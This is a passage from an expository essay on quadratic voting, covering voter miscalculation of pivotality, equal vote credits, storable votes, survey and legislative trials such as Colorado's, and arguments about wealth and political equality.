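A voter who has reached the polling station needs to know only which option she prefers under majority rule, but under quadratic voting she must also estimate the chance that one more vote would change the result. If her estimate is ten times too high, she will buy ten times too many votes. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that ordinary people could do this. They imagine a voter who values the result at $10,000 and has a one in a million chance of changing it with a single vote. She should buy 0.005 votes, for $0.000025. Someone who values the result at $100,000 should buy 0.05 votes, for a quarter of a cent.

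The first voter's expected gain, after paying for her votes, is also $0.000025, which is hardly a reason to vote. If people voted only when this gain exceeded the cost of turning out, quadratic voting would give too much weight to strong preferences. The gain is proportional to the square of a person's value, and in the model that Kaplow and Kominers use, her chance of turning out would be too. The number of votes she buys is proportional to her value, so the average number of votes per person, counting those who stay home, would be proportional to the cube of value. Suppose 1,000 people value option 1 at $3 each and 4,000 people value option 0 at $1 each. Option 0 is worth more in total, $4,000 against $3,000, but option 1 would win by a ratio of 27 votes to 4. Under majority rule, option 0 would win, because turnout would be proportional to value and each voter would have one vote.

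Kaplow and Kominers do not expect this to happen, because almost nobody would vote if people thought this way. They think most voters turn out from duty or habit, or because they want to tell their friends that they voted. Such a person is unlikely to pay $0.000025. She may well round it up to $1 and buy one vote. A voter who cares ten times as much may also spend $1, and then the result is the same as under majority rule.

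Relatively few such voters could change the result. Suppose 250,000 voters each buy one vote, regardless of how much they care, and another 750,000 calculate correctly. If each calculating voter values the result at $10,000, Kaplow and Kominers estimate that the calculating voters will buy about 30,000 votes in total. The estimate is rough because Kaplow and Kominers did not solve for the equilibrium, but the calculating voters would have to buy about eight times as many votes to match the other 250,000.

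People might instead ignore how likely their votes are to decide the outcome and spend more when they care more. Votes would then partly reflect how much people care, but not in the right proportion. If Ann and Bob spend $1 each and Carol spends $3 because she cares three times as much, she gets 1.73 votes and loses to their combined 2. To get three times as many votes as Ann, she would have to spend $9.

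Weyl is more optimistic about mistakes. He supposes that each voter buys the right number of votes multiplied by a random factor that averages 1 and is unrelated to her value. If the average value favours one side, these errors cancel out in a large group. It even helps if voters generally overestimate their chance of being pivotal, because ordinary voters then buy more votes and make it more expensive for an extremist to overturn the result.

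If the average value is zero, some inefficiency remains however large the group becomes. Weyl's formula for it is 1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + s²)), where s is the standard deviation of the random factor across people. When s is 1, the inefficiency is about 15 per cent. Majority rule is about 10 per cent inefficient if values follow a bell curve, so quadratic voting does worse once s passes 0.75. In another of Weyl's examples, where a few people care enormously, majority rule is 43 per cent inefficient, so quadratic voting does worse only if s exceeds 7. Unlike the random factor, rounding to one vote raises the votes of people who care little proportionally more than the votes of people who care a lot, so adding more voters does not cancel it out.

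Errors also don't cancel if they differ between the two sides. Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, expect this to be common, because people get much of their political information from organised groups on their own side. If Ann and Bob's group persuades them that pivotality is 40 per cent, and Carol still thinks it is 20 per cent, they buy 0.2 votes each and beat her by 0.4 votes to 0.3. Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting is no more likely than majority rule to be efficient.

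That seems too strong for lopsided cases. In the town deciding whether to build a park, the benefits were about 45 times the costs, so the opponents could defeat the park only if their estimate of pivotality were more than 45 times the supporters'. But pivotality is hard to estimate even roughly. Kaplow and Kominers cite a study of the 2008 American presidential election in which the chance of casting the deciding vote was around one in 10 million in a few states and less than one in a billion in several others. Voters who cannot tell which kind of state they live in could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

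## Quadratic voting with equal credits and how it has performed

Organisations that have tried quadratic voting have mostly replaced dollars with vote credits, an artificial currency that buys only votes. Everyone gets the same number, often 100, to divide among several questions. As with money, v votes on a question cost v squared credits. Unspent credits are worthless, so a person who casts more votes on one question gives up only the votes she could have cast on others. Georgescu and colleagues trace this version to Posner and the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who suggested it in 2017 as a way to use the rule in politics without real money.

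### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a town votes on a park, a library, a bus route and a car park. Carol values getting her way at 8 on the park, 4 on the library, 4 on the bus route and 2 on the car park. She thinks each additional vote she casts, on any question, has the same probability p of changing the result.

Another vote on the park is then worth 8p to her. If she already has v votes on it, another takes about 2v credits, so she gains about 8p/2v per credit. If she gains more per credit on the park than on the library, she should move credits to the park. She has no reason to move more credits once the gain per credit is the same on every question, which happens when her votes are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 4 : 2. The squares of these numbers add up to 100, so with 100 credits she casts 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes.

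In general, a person who has B credits and values the questions at u₁, u₂ and so on up to u_K casts this many votes on question k:

v_k = √B × u_k / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_K²)

The denominator is the square root of the sum of her squared values. With two questions, this is the length of the diagonal of a rectangle whose sides are the two values, by Pythagoras's theorem. For Carol, it is 10.

The formula no longer includes the probability p. A voter who overestimates her chance of being pivotal buys too many votes when she pays with money, but with credits, overestimating it by the same factor on every question doesn't change her ballot. Only differences between questions matter. If Carol thinks the car park vote is four times as likely as the park vote to be decided by a single ballot, she should treat the car park as worth 8 and cast equal votes on both. Casella and Sanchez note that nobody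 had worked out how rational voters would fill in such a ballot once they took each other's behaviour into account. They expect the assumption of constant pivotality to fail there, as it does with money, though perhaps by too little for voters to notice.

### Priorities and overall intensity

If everything on the ballot mattered twice as much to Carol, her values would be 16, 8, 8 and 4. Because the length of her list would also double, from 10 to 20, she would cast the same votes. Her ballot therefore shows how much she cares about the park compared with the library, but not how much she cares compared with Ann.

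Bargaining without payments has the same limitation. A valued two issues at 9 and 1, and B valued them at 1 and 9. With 100 credits each, A casts 9.9 votes on the first issue and 1.1 on the second, B does the reverse, and each wins the issue they care about more. Multiplying B's values by ten changes neither ballot, just as it left the Nash solution unchanged.

When there is only one question, everyone spends all their credits on it and the result is the same as under majority rule. Ann and Bob defeat Carol by 20 votes to 10, whether option 1 is worth 3 to her or 300. Equal credits therefore do not help an intense minority in a one-off decision, the case Dahl described.

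Equal credits can also help a permanent minority less than bargaining does. When Ann and Bob opposed Carol on ten equally important decisions, the Nash solution gave her three of them. With credits, if all three people spread their votes evenly, each casts about 3.2 votes on every decision and Carol loses all ten by 6.3 to 3.2. She wins a decision once it matters to her about 2.45 times as much as each of the others. She could also vote strategically by putting 50 credits on each of two decisions. That gives her 7.1 votes on each, enough to win both if Ann and Bob keep spreading their votes evenly.

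Casella and Sanchez explain that such a ballot picks the option with the larger total value on every question when either the length of the list is about the same for all voters or the group chooses to measure welfare after dividing each person's values by that length. They suggest that lengths might be similar when there are many questions. Having more questions would even out luck, since a person who happens to care little about the first four may care more about the next forty, but it would not help someone with more at stake in nearly all of them. For example, a resident who uses a wheelchair may be affected more than her neighbours by most of a town's decisions about streets and buildings, but she gets the same 100 credits as they do.

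A defender of equal credits can reply that this limitation is worth accepting because it encourages honesty. Voters gain nothing by claiming to care desperately about everything, since they can give one issue more weight only by giving another less. Whether the limitation is worth accepting depends on how much people really differ in how strongly they care overall, which this kind of ballot can't measure.

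### The choice of questions

A person's influence on one question depends on what else is on the ballot. In the Cambridge example, the tenth of residents who rented valued taller buildings at 100 each, and the homeowners who made up the rest valued stopping them at 1 each. On its own, the proposal lost by nine to one. Suppose the city adds a question about schools that is worth 20 to everyone. Each renter still casts 9.8 votes for the buildings, but the homeowners spend nearly all their credits on the schools and cast only 0.5 votes each against the buildings. For every hundred residents, the proposal wins by 98 votes to 45. If the added question is worth only 1 to everyone, the homeowners divide their credits evenly and the proposal loses by 636 to 100. The official who chooses the added question can therefore decide whether the buildings are approved, even if nobody changes their mind about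 them.

Grouping questions can have a similar effect. Someone who cares equally about n questions can cast 10/√n votes on each. Suppose a ballot contains four conservation measures, one of them a pesticide rule. A conservationist who cares equally about all four casts 5 votes on each, while a farmer who cares only about the pesticide rule casts 10 against it, enough to cancel out two conservationists. An official who wanted the pesticide rule to fail could schedule all four measures for the same day.

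Georgescu and colleagues prove that when several options compete for one win, adding another cannot reverse the order of two existing options, provided that people change only their votes on the new one. Voters who have already spent all their credits cannot meet this condition if they want to vote on the new option, because they must take votes away from something else. The theorem therefore does not rule out a reversal in that case.

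### Storable and cumulative votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler way to spread influence over several questions in 2005. Under storable votes, everyone gets a stock of votes to divide among a series of yes-or-no decisions, and each vote costs the same. Here is how Carol would vote under each rule if she thought her votes equally likely to matter on every question:

| Rule | Park (worth 8) | Library (4) | Bus route (4) | Car park (2) |
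|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One regular vote each and one bonus vote | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 votes at one credit each | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 credits at quadratic prices | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the third row, Carol buys no votes on the library because a vote on the park costs the same one credit and is always worth twice as much to her. Casella and the statistician Andrew Gelman proved that in a large electorate with independent values, a voter should put all her bonus votes on one question. They therefore recommended giving each person one regular vote per question and a single bonus vote. This ballot is easy to explain, but it shows only which question matters most to each voter.

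Giving each voter a single bonus vote can still help a minority. In a committee of seven that always splits four to three, the three minority members cast six votes on a decision if they all use their bonus votes on it. The majority has four regular votes, so the minority wins if no more than one majority member uses a bonus vote on that decision.

Casella and Sanchez summarise a model that quantifies the benefit, assuming that voters are independent and that neither side is favoured in advance. If there are four questions and intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average intensity is 0.5, but a voter's strongest preference averages 0.8. She casts one vote on each question and a fifth on the one she cares about most, so the average intensity across her votes is (4 × 0.5 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.56. The group's expected gain over tossing coins is 12 per cent larger than under majority rule.

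Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) studied groups with a fixed minority that would have lost every decision under majority rule. With storable votes the minority won some decisions, with little loss to the majority, but fewer than it would have won if the group had maximised total welfare. Columbia University's *Storable votes*, a project page on an experiment by Casella and colleagues, reports that participants did not find the strategies that theory recommends, but they cast more votes when they cared more, which brought total welfare close to the prediction. This suggests that such rules may not be too complicated to use, although the experimenters had told participants what each win was worth, which voters in a referendum have to work out for themselves.

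Cumulative voting is an older, related method in which people elect several candidates at once and can give more than one vote to the same candidate. Suppose 100 shareholders with five votes each elect a five-member board. If 17 of them give all 85 of their votes to one candidate, the other 83 shareholders have 415 votes, which is only 83 each when split evenly among five rivals, so the 17 are sure to win a seat. They would win it even if they hardly cared who sat on the board, so the rule protects minorities according to their size and coordination. People seem to like being able to concentrate their votes. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) surveyed 27 students, and three-quarters preferred cumulative voting to ranking. They rated it 7.6 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, compared with 6.1 for ranking.

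### Four propositions in California

In May 2016 Casella and Sanchez tried storable votes and quadratic voting on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's California ballot. One would bring back bilingual classes in public schools. Another would make state police check the immigration status of anyone who committed an infraction and report undocumented immigrants. A third would make teachers wait five years for tenure instead of two, and the fourth would require a public vote on infrastructure projects of more than $2 billion. The 647 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first said how they would vote and then divided their 100 importance points.

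Casella and Sanchez then assigned each person at random to one of the two rules. The storable votes group had a regular vote on every proposition and one bonus vote. The quadratic group got a simplified ballot that needed no software or training video. Each person in that group chose one of four sets of votes: four blue votes with a weight of 1 each, three green votes with a weight of 1.2 each, two yellow votes with a weight of 1.5 each, or one red vote with a weight of 2. Under exact quadratic voting, the weights would be 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. With values of 8, 4, 4 and 2, Carol would come closest to her ideal ballot by choosing green. Participants had some reason to vote seriously, because the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

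Both rules produced the same four results as majority rule. The immigration proposition came closest to a different result. In the quadratic group, it lost by 136 to 130 when Casella and Sanchez counted people and by 124.6 to 124.4 when they counted quadratic votes. In the storable votes group, its supporters had given it more points than its opponents had, so by that measure it should have passed. It lost by four votes under majority rule and by eleven with the bonus votes included. Some supporters who ranked it first had used their bonus votes on other propositions, but so few people were involved that this could easily be chance.

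Because each person's votes all come out of one budget, each group counts as a single observation. Casella and Sanchez therefore simulated 10,000 elections for each group by bootstrapping. They drew people at random from the group, allowing repeats, until they had an electorate of the original size, and recounted the votes. They did this with the votes actually cast and with three other patterns of behaviour: a statistical model of those votes, the best use of votes in theory, and an equal mixture of the best use and random choice. The table gives averages over all four patterns except in the last row. In the rows on welfare, 0 per cent is the expected result of deciding every proposition by coin toss, and 100 per cent means that every proposition went to the side with more points.

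| | Storable votes group | Quadratic voting group |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample after exclusions | 306 | 313 |
| Elections in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible welfare gain under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Share of possible welfare gain under the new rule | 85% | 98% |
| Elections with a minority victory in which total welfare fell | 11% | 31% |
| The same, using the votes people actually cast | 28% | 36% |

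Both rules did better than majority rule on average, but none of the differences in welfare shares is statistically significant. Majority rule happened to do so well in the quadratic voting group that there was little left to gain, so the 98 per cent for quadratic voting does not mean that it beat storable votes. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the two groups, quadratic voting reached 97 per cent, storable votes 94 per cent and majority rule 89 per cent, again without significant differences. Minorities won at least once in 34 per cent of the pooled elections under quadratic voting and 18 per cent under storable votes.

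The last two rows are less favourable to reform. When a minority won under quadratic voting, the group was worse off in about a third of cases, partly because people concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single red vote, when in theory only 24 per cent should have, and fewer than 10 per cent chose the four blue ones. Casella and Sanchez found that adding a compulsory regular vote on each proposition would have reduced the share of harmful cases from 31 to 18 per cent, but minorities would have won less often. In the simulated elections that a minority won, inequality in how far people got what they cared about fell in 73 per cent of cases under storable votes and 67 per cent under quadratic voting.

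The figure of 30 to 35 per cent probably overstates how often minorities would win in a real referendum. An electorate of about 310 people varies a lot from one draw to the next, so chance decides the close contests. As more voters were drawn from the same people and voted as they did, the results would approach those of the original groups, in which no minority won.

Another limitation is that the importance points, like equal credits, leave out overall intensity. The rules seem to respond modestly to people's priorities, but Casella and Sanchez cannot use these points to test whether equal credits lose something important by omitting overall intensity.

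### Comparisons with rating scales

Other researchers have used quadratic ballots as opinion surveys and compared them with the usual Likert scale, on which people rate how strongly they favour or oppose something. A Likert scale doesn't limit the number of strong ratings, so a respondent can strongly favour everything. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned registered American voters to a seven-point Likert scale, a quadratic ballot with 100 credits, or both. About a thousand people completed each version, and all of them considered the same ten proposals, including background checks for gun buyers and a near-total ban on abortion.

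People took more trouble over the quadratic ballot. They spent an average of 132 seconds on it, compared with 102 on the rating scale, and revised their answers five times instead of once. Among those who completed both, 13 per cent gave strong opinions on at least eight of the ten proposals on the rating scale. If three or more votes count as a strong opinion, only 7 per cent did so on the quadratic ballot.

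At the end, participants could ask for information on how to take action on each issue. Of the strong supporters on the rating scale, 42 per cent did. The figure was almost the same, 43 per cent, among people who cast three or more votes for a proposal, but it was lower for those who cast exactly three and higher for those who cast more. The ballot therefore distinguished between people whom the scale grouped together. Ticking a box takes very little effort, though, and wanting information doesn't show that someone would give up an evening to act on the issue.

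Participants liked the quadratic ballot slightly less, rating the experience 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5. Some complained that the prices prevented them from saying what they felt. Quarfoot and colleagues also noticed surprisingly few zeros, and suspect that people spent leftover credits on proposals they had no view about. Someone who casts nine votes on one question and four on another has used 97 of 100 credits, and the remaining three can buy one vote on each of three other questions, which would count in a real decision.

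Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *I can show what I really like*, ran two randomised experiments, asking people about their support for various charities in one and about features of online video in the other. According to a summary by the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), participants also said how much of a possible $35 prize they would donate towards each option. Quadratic ballots matched the donations better than rating scales did, provided that people had enough credits. Small credit budgets did worse than medium or large ones, perhaps because people must cast whole votes and the credits needed rise with the square of the number of votes, so someone with few credits has hardly any choices.

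The most demanding comparison is *Who cares?* by Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, who surveyed 3,551 Americans from a nationally representative panel in October 2018. One group used a rating scale, a second used the scale and also said how important each issue was to them personally, and a third had 100 credits to spend on ten issues. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. (The researchers later discovered that their funding rules barred political donations, so they paid the winners in full, but respondents did not know this when they chose.) Some months later, part of the sample had the chance to write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

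Votes predicted donations better than ratings did on both issues. The difference in giving between people at opposite ends of the scale was larger under the quadratic ballot, by 0.59 standard deviations for gun control and 0.37 for immigration. Votes also better predicted the length of letters about abortion, but not about the minimum wage. Adding the importance question to the rating scale narrowed the gap in predicting donations. The quadratic ballot was still clearly better than that combination on gun control, but its remaining lead on immigration could be due to chance. The combination has 23 possible answers, more than people used on the quadratic ballot, so a finer scale alone does not explain the result.

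The quadratic ballot also revealed self-interest that the rating scale did not. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women on the scale, but when people voted with credits, those who cast more votes for it were more likely to be women. Similarly, those who cast more votes for parental leave were more likely to have just had a child or to be planning one.

This is some evidence that votes reflect differences in how much people care, even though everyone has the same budget. On average, a person who casts six votes for gun control will give up more for it than one who casts two. But Cavaillé and colleagues warn that two people who each cast three votes may not care equally, and donations are an imperfect check because they also depend on generosity and on how much a person needs $100. They also don't know how the list of issues affects the answers, or whether the quadratic pricing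 matters. A fixed budget at one credit per vote might make people think just as hard. Six per cent of respondents dropped out of the quadratic ballot, against 1 per cent for the other methods.

All three studies test quadratic ballots as a way to measure opinion. The totals did not decide anything, so respondents lacked the reasons that voters in a binding vote have to abandon a hopeless cause or concentrate their credits on a close one.

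### Uses by governments and parties

Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a competition for projects that use public data and technology, gave each judge 99 points to spend on votes for the entries. The points required were the square of the number of votes, so ten votes for one project would have required 100, and no judge could spend everything on a single project. The organisers considered it a success because judges in earlier years had tended to follow one another. Volt Germany, a small pro-European party, used quadratic voting to rank topics for its manifesto at a congress in Leipzig. Most members cast two or three votes on education and a few cast between five and seven, so the ballot showed a minority with strong preferences that a show of hands would have missed. The city council of Gramado in Brazil has used the method to set its priorities for the year.

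In Harlem, residents used quadratic voting to choose among spending proposals. The pilot was run by RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes the method. Its report, *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, concludes that online quadratic voting can be secure and practical, and that organisers should worry most about whether people can reach and understand the ballot. These cases show that ordinary voters and officials can use the system, but not that it led to better decisions, because nobody ran an ordinary vote alongside it and compared the results.

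The longest trial in a legislature took place in Colorado. In April 2019, Democrats in the state House had 107 bills to choose from and too little money to fund them all. Each member got 100 tokens. A bill on equal pay for women came first with 60 votes, and no member spent everything on one bill. This contrasts sharply with the Californians who chose the red vote, though a legislator choosing among 107 bills, some sponsored by colleagues, has more reason to spread her support.

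The vote was advisory, and the legislature still had to debate and pass each bill in public, but the results seem to have mattered. *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024), by the public radio station KUNC, quotes former senator Kerry Donovan, who blamed a low ranking for the death of her 2022 bill on investigating wildfires. Members voted anonymously, so she could not find out who had failed to support it. In the next round, Democrats ranked 140 bills and this time published the totals, but not how each member had voted, according to KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023).

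A conservative group, the Public Trust Institute, sued in July 2023, and in January 2024 a Denver judge, David Goldberg, ruled that the secret vote broke the state's open meetings law. COLab, a Colorado news organisation, reports that he called the process "a useful tool", and The Colorado Sun reports that he said Democrats could keep using it if they made members' votes public. At a hearing before the ruling, he had asked whether the system let legislators hide how strongly they felt about public matters, a concern that assumes constituents are entitled to know this.

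Democrats chose to replace the quadratic vote with a new process, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, and by late 2026 there was no public sign that they had brought it back. Legislators might not want to publish quadratic ballots, which would reveal how little they cared about a colleague's bill. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reports that members now picked their top bills in three categories on an online form, under their own names. The form recorded which bills members chose but not how much each one mattered to them. Among the bills that needed more than $200,000, five tied for first place in the Senate.

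## Wealth and equal political influence

Each Democrat in Colorado's House had 100 tokens, regardless of wealth. In the original form of quadratic voting, however, votes cost dollars, so a rich person can buy more votes than a poor person without giving up anything she would miss. Ben Laurence, a philosopher, and Itai Sher, an economist, examined this objection in 2017 and found that paid votes can do more or less good than majority rule, depending on whether rich and poor people want different things. They also argued that selling votes in an unequal society makes even good decisions less legitimate.

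### When the rich outbid the poor

Suppose a cleaner and a landlord care equally about a decision, and each would gain 100 units of welfare by winning. An extra dollar is worth 1 unit to the cleaner but only a fifth of a unit to the landlord, who already has most of what he wants. The cleaner will pay up to $100 to win, and the landlord up to $500. In general, a person will pay up to u/b, where u is the welfare she gains by winning and b is the welfare she gets from one more dollar. People buy votes in proportion to what they would pay, so the landlord buys five times as many as the cleaner.

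Changing the price schedule won't solve this. Laurence and Sher conclude that no single schedule always picks the option that does more good. Such a schedule would have to work when a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and in that case only a quadratic price always picks the option with the larger total gain. But the quadratic price fails when the two sides have different amounts of money. If winning brings the landlord only 50 units, he will still pay $250 and beat the cleaner, who has twice as much to gain.

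Giving the rich too much weight does no harm if their preferences are distributed in the same way as everyone else's. Suppose that three in ten people want a ban on fireworks with an intensity of 5, seven in ten oppose it with an intensity of 1, and these proportions are the same among rich and poor. For every 15 votes that poor supporters buy, poor opponents buy 7. Each rich person buys more votes, but the ratio of support to opposition is the same, at 75 to 35. The ban passes, as it should, though it would lose under majority rule. Laurence and Sher prove that quadratic voting always picks the better option when every strength of feeling is equally common among rich and poor, provided that everyone has the same view of how likely an extra vote is to change the outcome.

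Now suppose that rich and poor disagree. Of every 100 people, 20 are rich, and a dollar is again worth a fifth as much to them as to the other 80. A proposal would cost each rich person 1 unit of welfare and bring a gain to each poor person:

| Gain to each poor person | Better option | Majority rule | Quadratic voting with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Reject | Passes | Rejects |
| Between 0.25 and 1.25 | Pass | Passes | Rejects |
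| Above 1.25 | Pass | Passes | Passes |

The proposal does more good than harm if 80 times each poor person's gain exceeds the rich's total loss of 20, which requires a gain above 0.25. Majority rule passes it whatever the gain, because the poor have 80 of the 100 votes. Under quadratic voting, each rich person's loss counts five times, so the proposal passes only if 80 times the gain exceeds 100, which requires a gain above 1.25. Laurence and Sher call the range below 0.25 "tyranny of the majority" and the range from 0.25 to 1.25 the "corrupting influence of money". The second range grows with inequality. If a dollar were worth a fiftieth as much to the rich as to the poor, rather than a fifth, quadratic voting would wrongly reject the proposal for gains from 0.25 to 12.5, while majority rule would still wrongly pass it only for gains below 0.25.

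The example depends on the poor being the majority. If 80 of the 100 were rich and 20 were poor, the proposal should pass once each poor person gained more than 4. It would never pass under majority rule, but it would pass under quadratic voting once each poor person gained more than 20. Paid votes would still disadvantage the poor, but less than majority rule would. Posner and Weyl similarly warn against assuming that majority rule naturally favours the poor, since the top 51 per cent of earners can form a majority as easily as the bottom 51 per cent.

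### Refunds, transfers and taxes

One rich person could not easily buy an election. Posner and Weyl calculate that €2.5 billion, about half the fortune of Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire former prime minister of Italy, would have bought him 50,000 votes, less than 0.2 per cent of the total in a general election. But the quadratic price restrains the rich much less as a group. If each poor person in the table gains 1 unit, each rich person buys only five times as many votes as a poor one, but the 20 rich people still outvote the 80 poor people.

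Posner and Weyl also point out that the rich would have to pay for their influence and the refunds would pass much of this money to people who need it more. In a large electorate, though, the amounts would be tiny. Suppose a unit of welfare is worth $1,000 to a poor person and $5,000 to a rich one, and one more vote has a one in 10,000 chance of changing the result. If each poor person again stands to gain 1 unit, she buys 0.05 votes for a quarter of a cent, while each rich person buys 0.25 votes for about 6 cents. For every hundred people, the proposal loses by 5 votes to 4. After the refund, each poor person has gained about a cent but missed out on a benefit worth $1,000 to her.

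Posner and Weyl imagine a proposal that simply moves money, taking $1 from everyone in the bottom half of the income distribution and giving $50 to everyone in the top 1 per cent. A rich person would spend at most $49 to support it, which buys seven votes. The fifty people who pay for her $50 could outvote her by spending 25 cents each on half a vote. Posner and Weyl conclude that taking from the poor to pay the rich would never succeed. But if people buy votes in proportion to the dollars they stand to gain or lose, the vote is tied, because each rich person's $50 gain equals the combined loss of the fifty people who pay for it. Only the cost of running the scheme would then defeat it.

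A scheme that took $50 from each rich person and gave $1 to each of fifty poor people would fail for the same reason, though it would do much more good. Laurence and Sher therefore think quadratic voting cannot settle questions of pure distribution. A vote on whether to compensate the losers from an earlier decision would also deadlock. The winners could compensate the losers but would not have to, which weakens the argument that choosing the option with the larger dollar value can leave everyone better off.

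Posner and Weyl expect some redistribution to pass anyway. People who did not know their place in society would all vote for taxes and benefits as insurance, and Posner and Weyl think real people are uncertain enough about their futures to do something similar, because anyone might fall ill or lose a job. Laurence and Sher reply that people who all faced the same risks would agree under any voting rule. Real people already know whether they were born rich or poor, and those born poor need more than insurance against future bad luck.

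Weyl has a more technical defence, which Laurence and Sher report from their correspondence with him. If the government had already set income tax at the best possible rates, moving another dollar from rich to poor would do as much harm as good, because it would discourage work and reduce tax revenue. Once these effects are counted, a dollar would be equally valuable whoever had it, so adding up dollars would be a fair way to add up welfare. Weyl thinks rich countries are close enough to this ideal. Laurence and Sher doubt it, and ask how close is close enough. They also suspect that the argument fails for policies with large effects, and point out that a voting rule must also work in bad times, when taxes may be far from ideal.

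Tax policy also seems irrelevant to some disputes. If the opponents of same-sex marriage are richer than its supporters, they may be willing to pay more in total. Transferring enough money from the opponents to the supporters would make the supporters willing to pay more, even though nobody would have changed their mind about marriage or come to care about it less.

### An equal opportunity to influence decisions

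Laurence and Sher's other objection would apply even if paid votes always led to the best decision. They imagine two countries that go to war for equally good reasons, one after a democratic decision and the other on the orders of an authoritarian government. People under the authoritarian government can complain that nobody consulted them, but people in the democracy have no such complaint, even if they rightly opposed the war. Laurence and Sher propose that a legitimate procedure for major public decisions must consult citizens and give them an equal opportunity to influence the outcome.

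This does not require people to cast equal numbers of votes. If Ann and Bob are equally rich and Ann buys more votes because she cares more, Bob has no complaint, since he could have bought as many at about the same sacrifice. If Bob is much poorer, he would have had to sacrifice more to buy as many. If poor people cannot afford any votes, paid voting has the same effect as barring them from the polls. Laurence and Sher regard smaller inequalities as milder forms of the same problem.

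Weyl asked them why public decisions should differ from the many other things that rich people can buy more of. They answer that public decisions include the rules that determine who gets rich. Inequality is easier to justify to the people who have least if they had an equal chance to contest those rules.

Laurence and Sher compare this equal claim to joint ownership. If one of two joint owners says he should decide what to do with their property because he cares more, the other can reply that it belongs to both of them equally. This is a good argument against letting the richer owner buy control, but a weaker one against counting strength of preference at all. Ann, Bob and Carol may own a house in equal shares, but Carol's share is worth little to her if the other two outvote her on everything. They accept that joint owners of several things may negotiate who gets which, and they think quadratic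 voting with equal credits allows something similar.

Wodak (2023), in *Political Equality of What?*, describes equal opportunity for influence as the dominant view of what political equality requires. Australia provides a difficult case for this view. For some years, First Nations citizens there had the right to vote but, unlike other citizens, no legal duty to do so. They had no less opportunity for influence than other citizens, but they probably exerted less influence.

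Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, argue that people need enough political influence, though perhaps not equal influence. In practice, their view comes close to one person, one vote, because influence is a positional good, whose value to a person depends on how much others have. A single vote makes its owner a dictator if nobody else can vote, but is worth very little if everyone else has two. On this view, a poor voter could have a complaint about paid votes even if she kept her one vote.

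Recent work on weighted votes is also divided. Unlike *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, Li (2022) argues that justice requires equal votes because people have equal moral standing. Neither position supports selling votes. Angell and Huseby, who want to weight votes by stakes, admit that the rich might gain influence through their property and investments. They reply that a few poor people who stand to lose a place central to their traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment at risk. They also give more weight to the interests of people who have little control over their lives. They still concede that some rich people would have more influence than some poor people. Selling votes would give the billionaire an advantage without adjusting for what the poor have at stake or how little control they have over their lives.

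A defender of paid votes could say that the rich get extra influence only as a side effect of a rule that benefits everyone. Daniel Viehoff's *Power and Equality* leaves some room for this, since it accepts unequal power if society justifies it in a way compatible with people's basic moral equality. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) objects that a benevolent and competent dictator might meet this standard. Everyone might be better off under the dictator's rule but would still be subordinate to the dictator.

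### Money that already buys influence

Posner and Weyl want critics to compare paid votes with current politics, in which the rich already donate to campaigns and hire lobbyists. They expect paid votes to make this kind of spending less worthwhile. Campaigns now target people who hardly care, because a little advertising can change their votes. Under quadratic voting, such people would buy few votes, so campaigns would turn to passionate voters, who Posner and Weyl think may be more open to reasoned argument. That seems optimistic, because campaigns would have a reason to make reliable voters angrier that they don't have under majority rule, since a supporter who comes to care twice as much buys twice as many votes. Lobbyists would also still want to influence which proposals reach the ballot and how officials word them.

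Laurence and Sher say that Posner and Weyl would need evidence for their prediction. They also think that an advantage for the rich is worse when it is part of the voting rule than when it comes from donations or contacts, because it sends a stronger signal that society does not care about equal influence. This difference may matter little to people who lose to lobbyists. A more practical worry is that the rich could use an advantage in the voting rule to protect their other advantages. Suppose the proposal in the table is a cap on campaign donations. Majority rule would pass it, but quadratic voting would let the rich block it even if each poor person stood to gain as much as each rich person stood to lose.

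*Wealth, Power, and Equality* treats donation bans and limits on lobbying as a straightforward remedy and says that money buys much less political influence in Sweden than in the United States. But Estlund (2000), in *Political Quality*, argues that campaign spending pays for information and argument that help voters decide well. If a law cuts everyone's spending to a level all can afford, decisions may get worse.

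Estlund would sell campaign vouchers at rising prices instead. In his example, 200,000 voters each start by contributing $5 to campaigns. Anyone may then buy up to five vouchers, each worth $50 to a campaign. The first costs $50, the second $87.50, and the fifth about $469. If 1 per cent of voters buy one voucher, another 1 per cent buy two, and so on up to five, the money they pay above face value would fund a free voucher worth about $14 for everyone else. The biggest spenders would then contribute $255 each to campaigns, and nobody would contribute less than $19.

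The prices rise as they do in quadratic voting, but everyone still has one vote on election day, and the extra money gives other people political influence instead of cash. An ordinary voter contributes almost four times as much as before, but total spending rises from $1 million to about $5.1 million, so her share falls by about a quarter. She is probably better off if campaign money mainly improves public discussion, but she has less relative influence if it mainly helps one side beat the other, as Bengtson and Nielsen's point about positional goods implies. Estlund's argument therefore does little to support selling votes, since extra votes for the rich do not give other voters any new information or arguments.

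### Wealth-adjusted prices and equal credits

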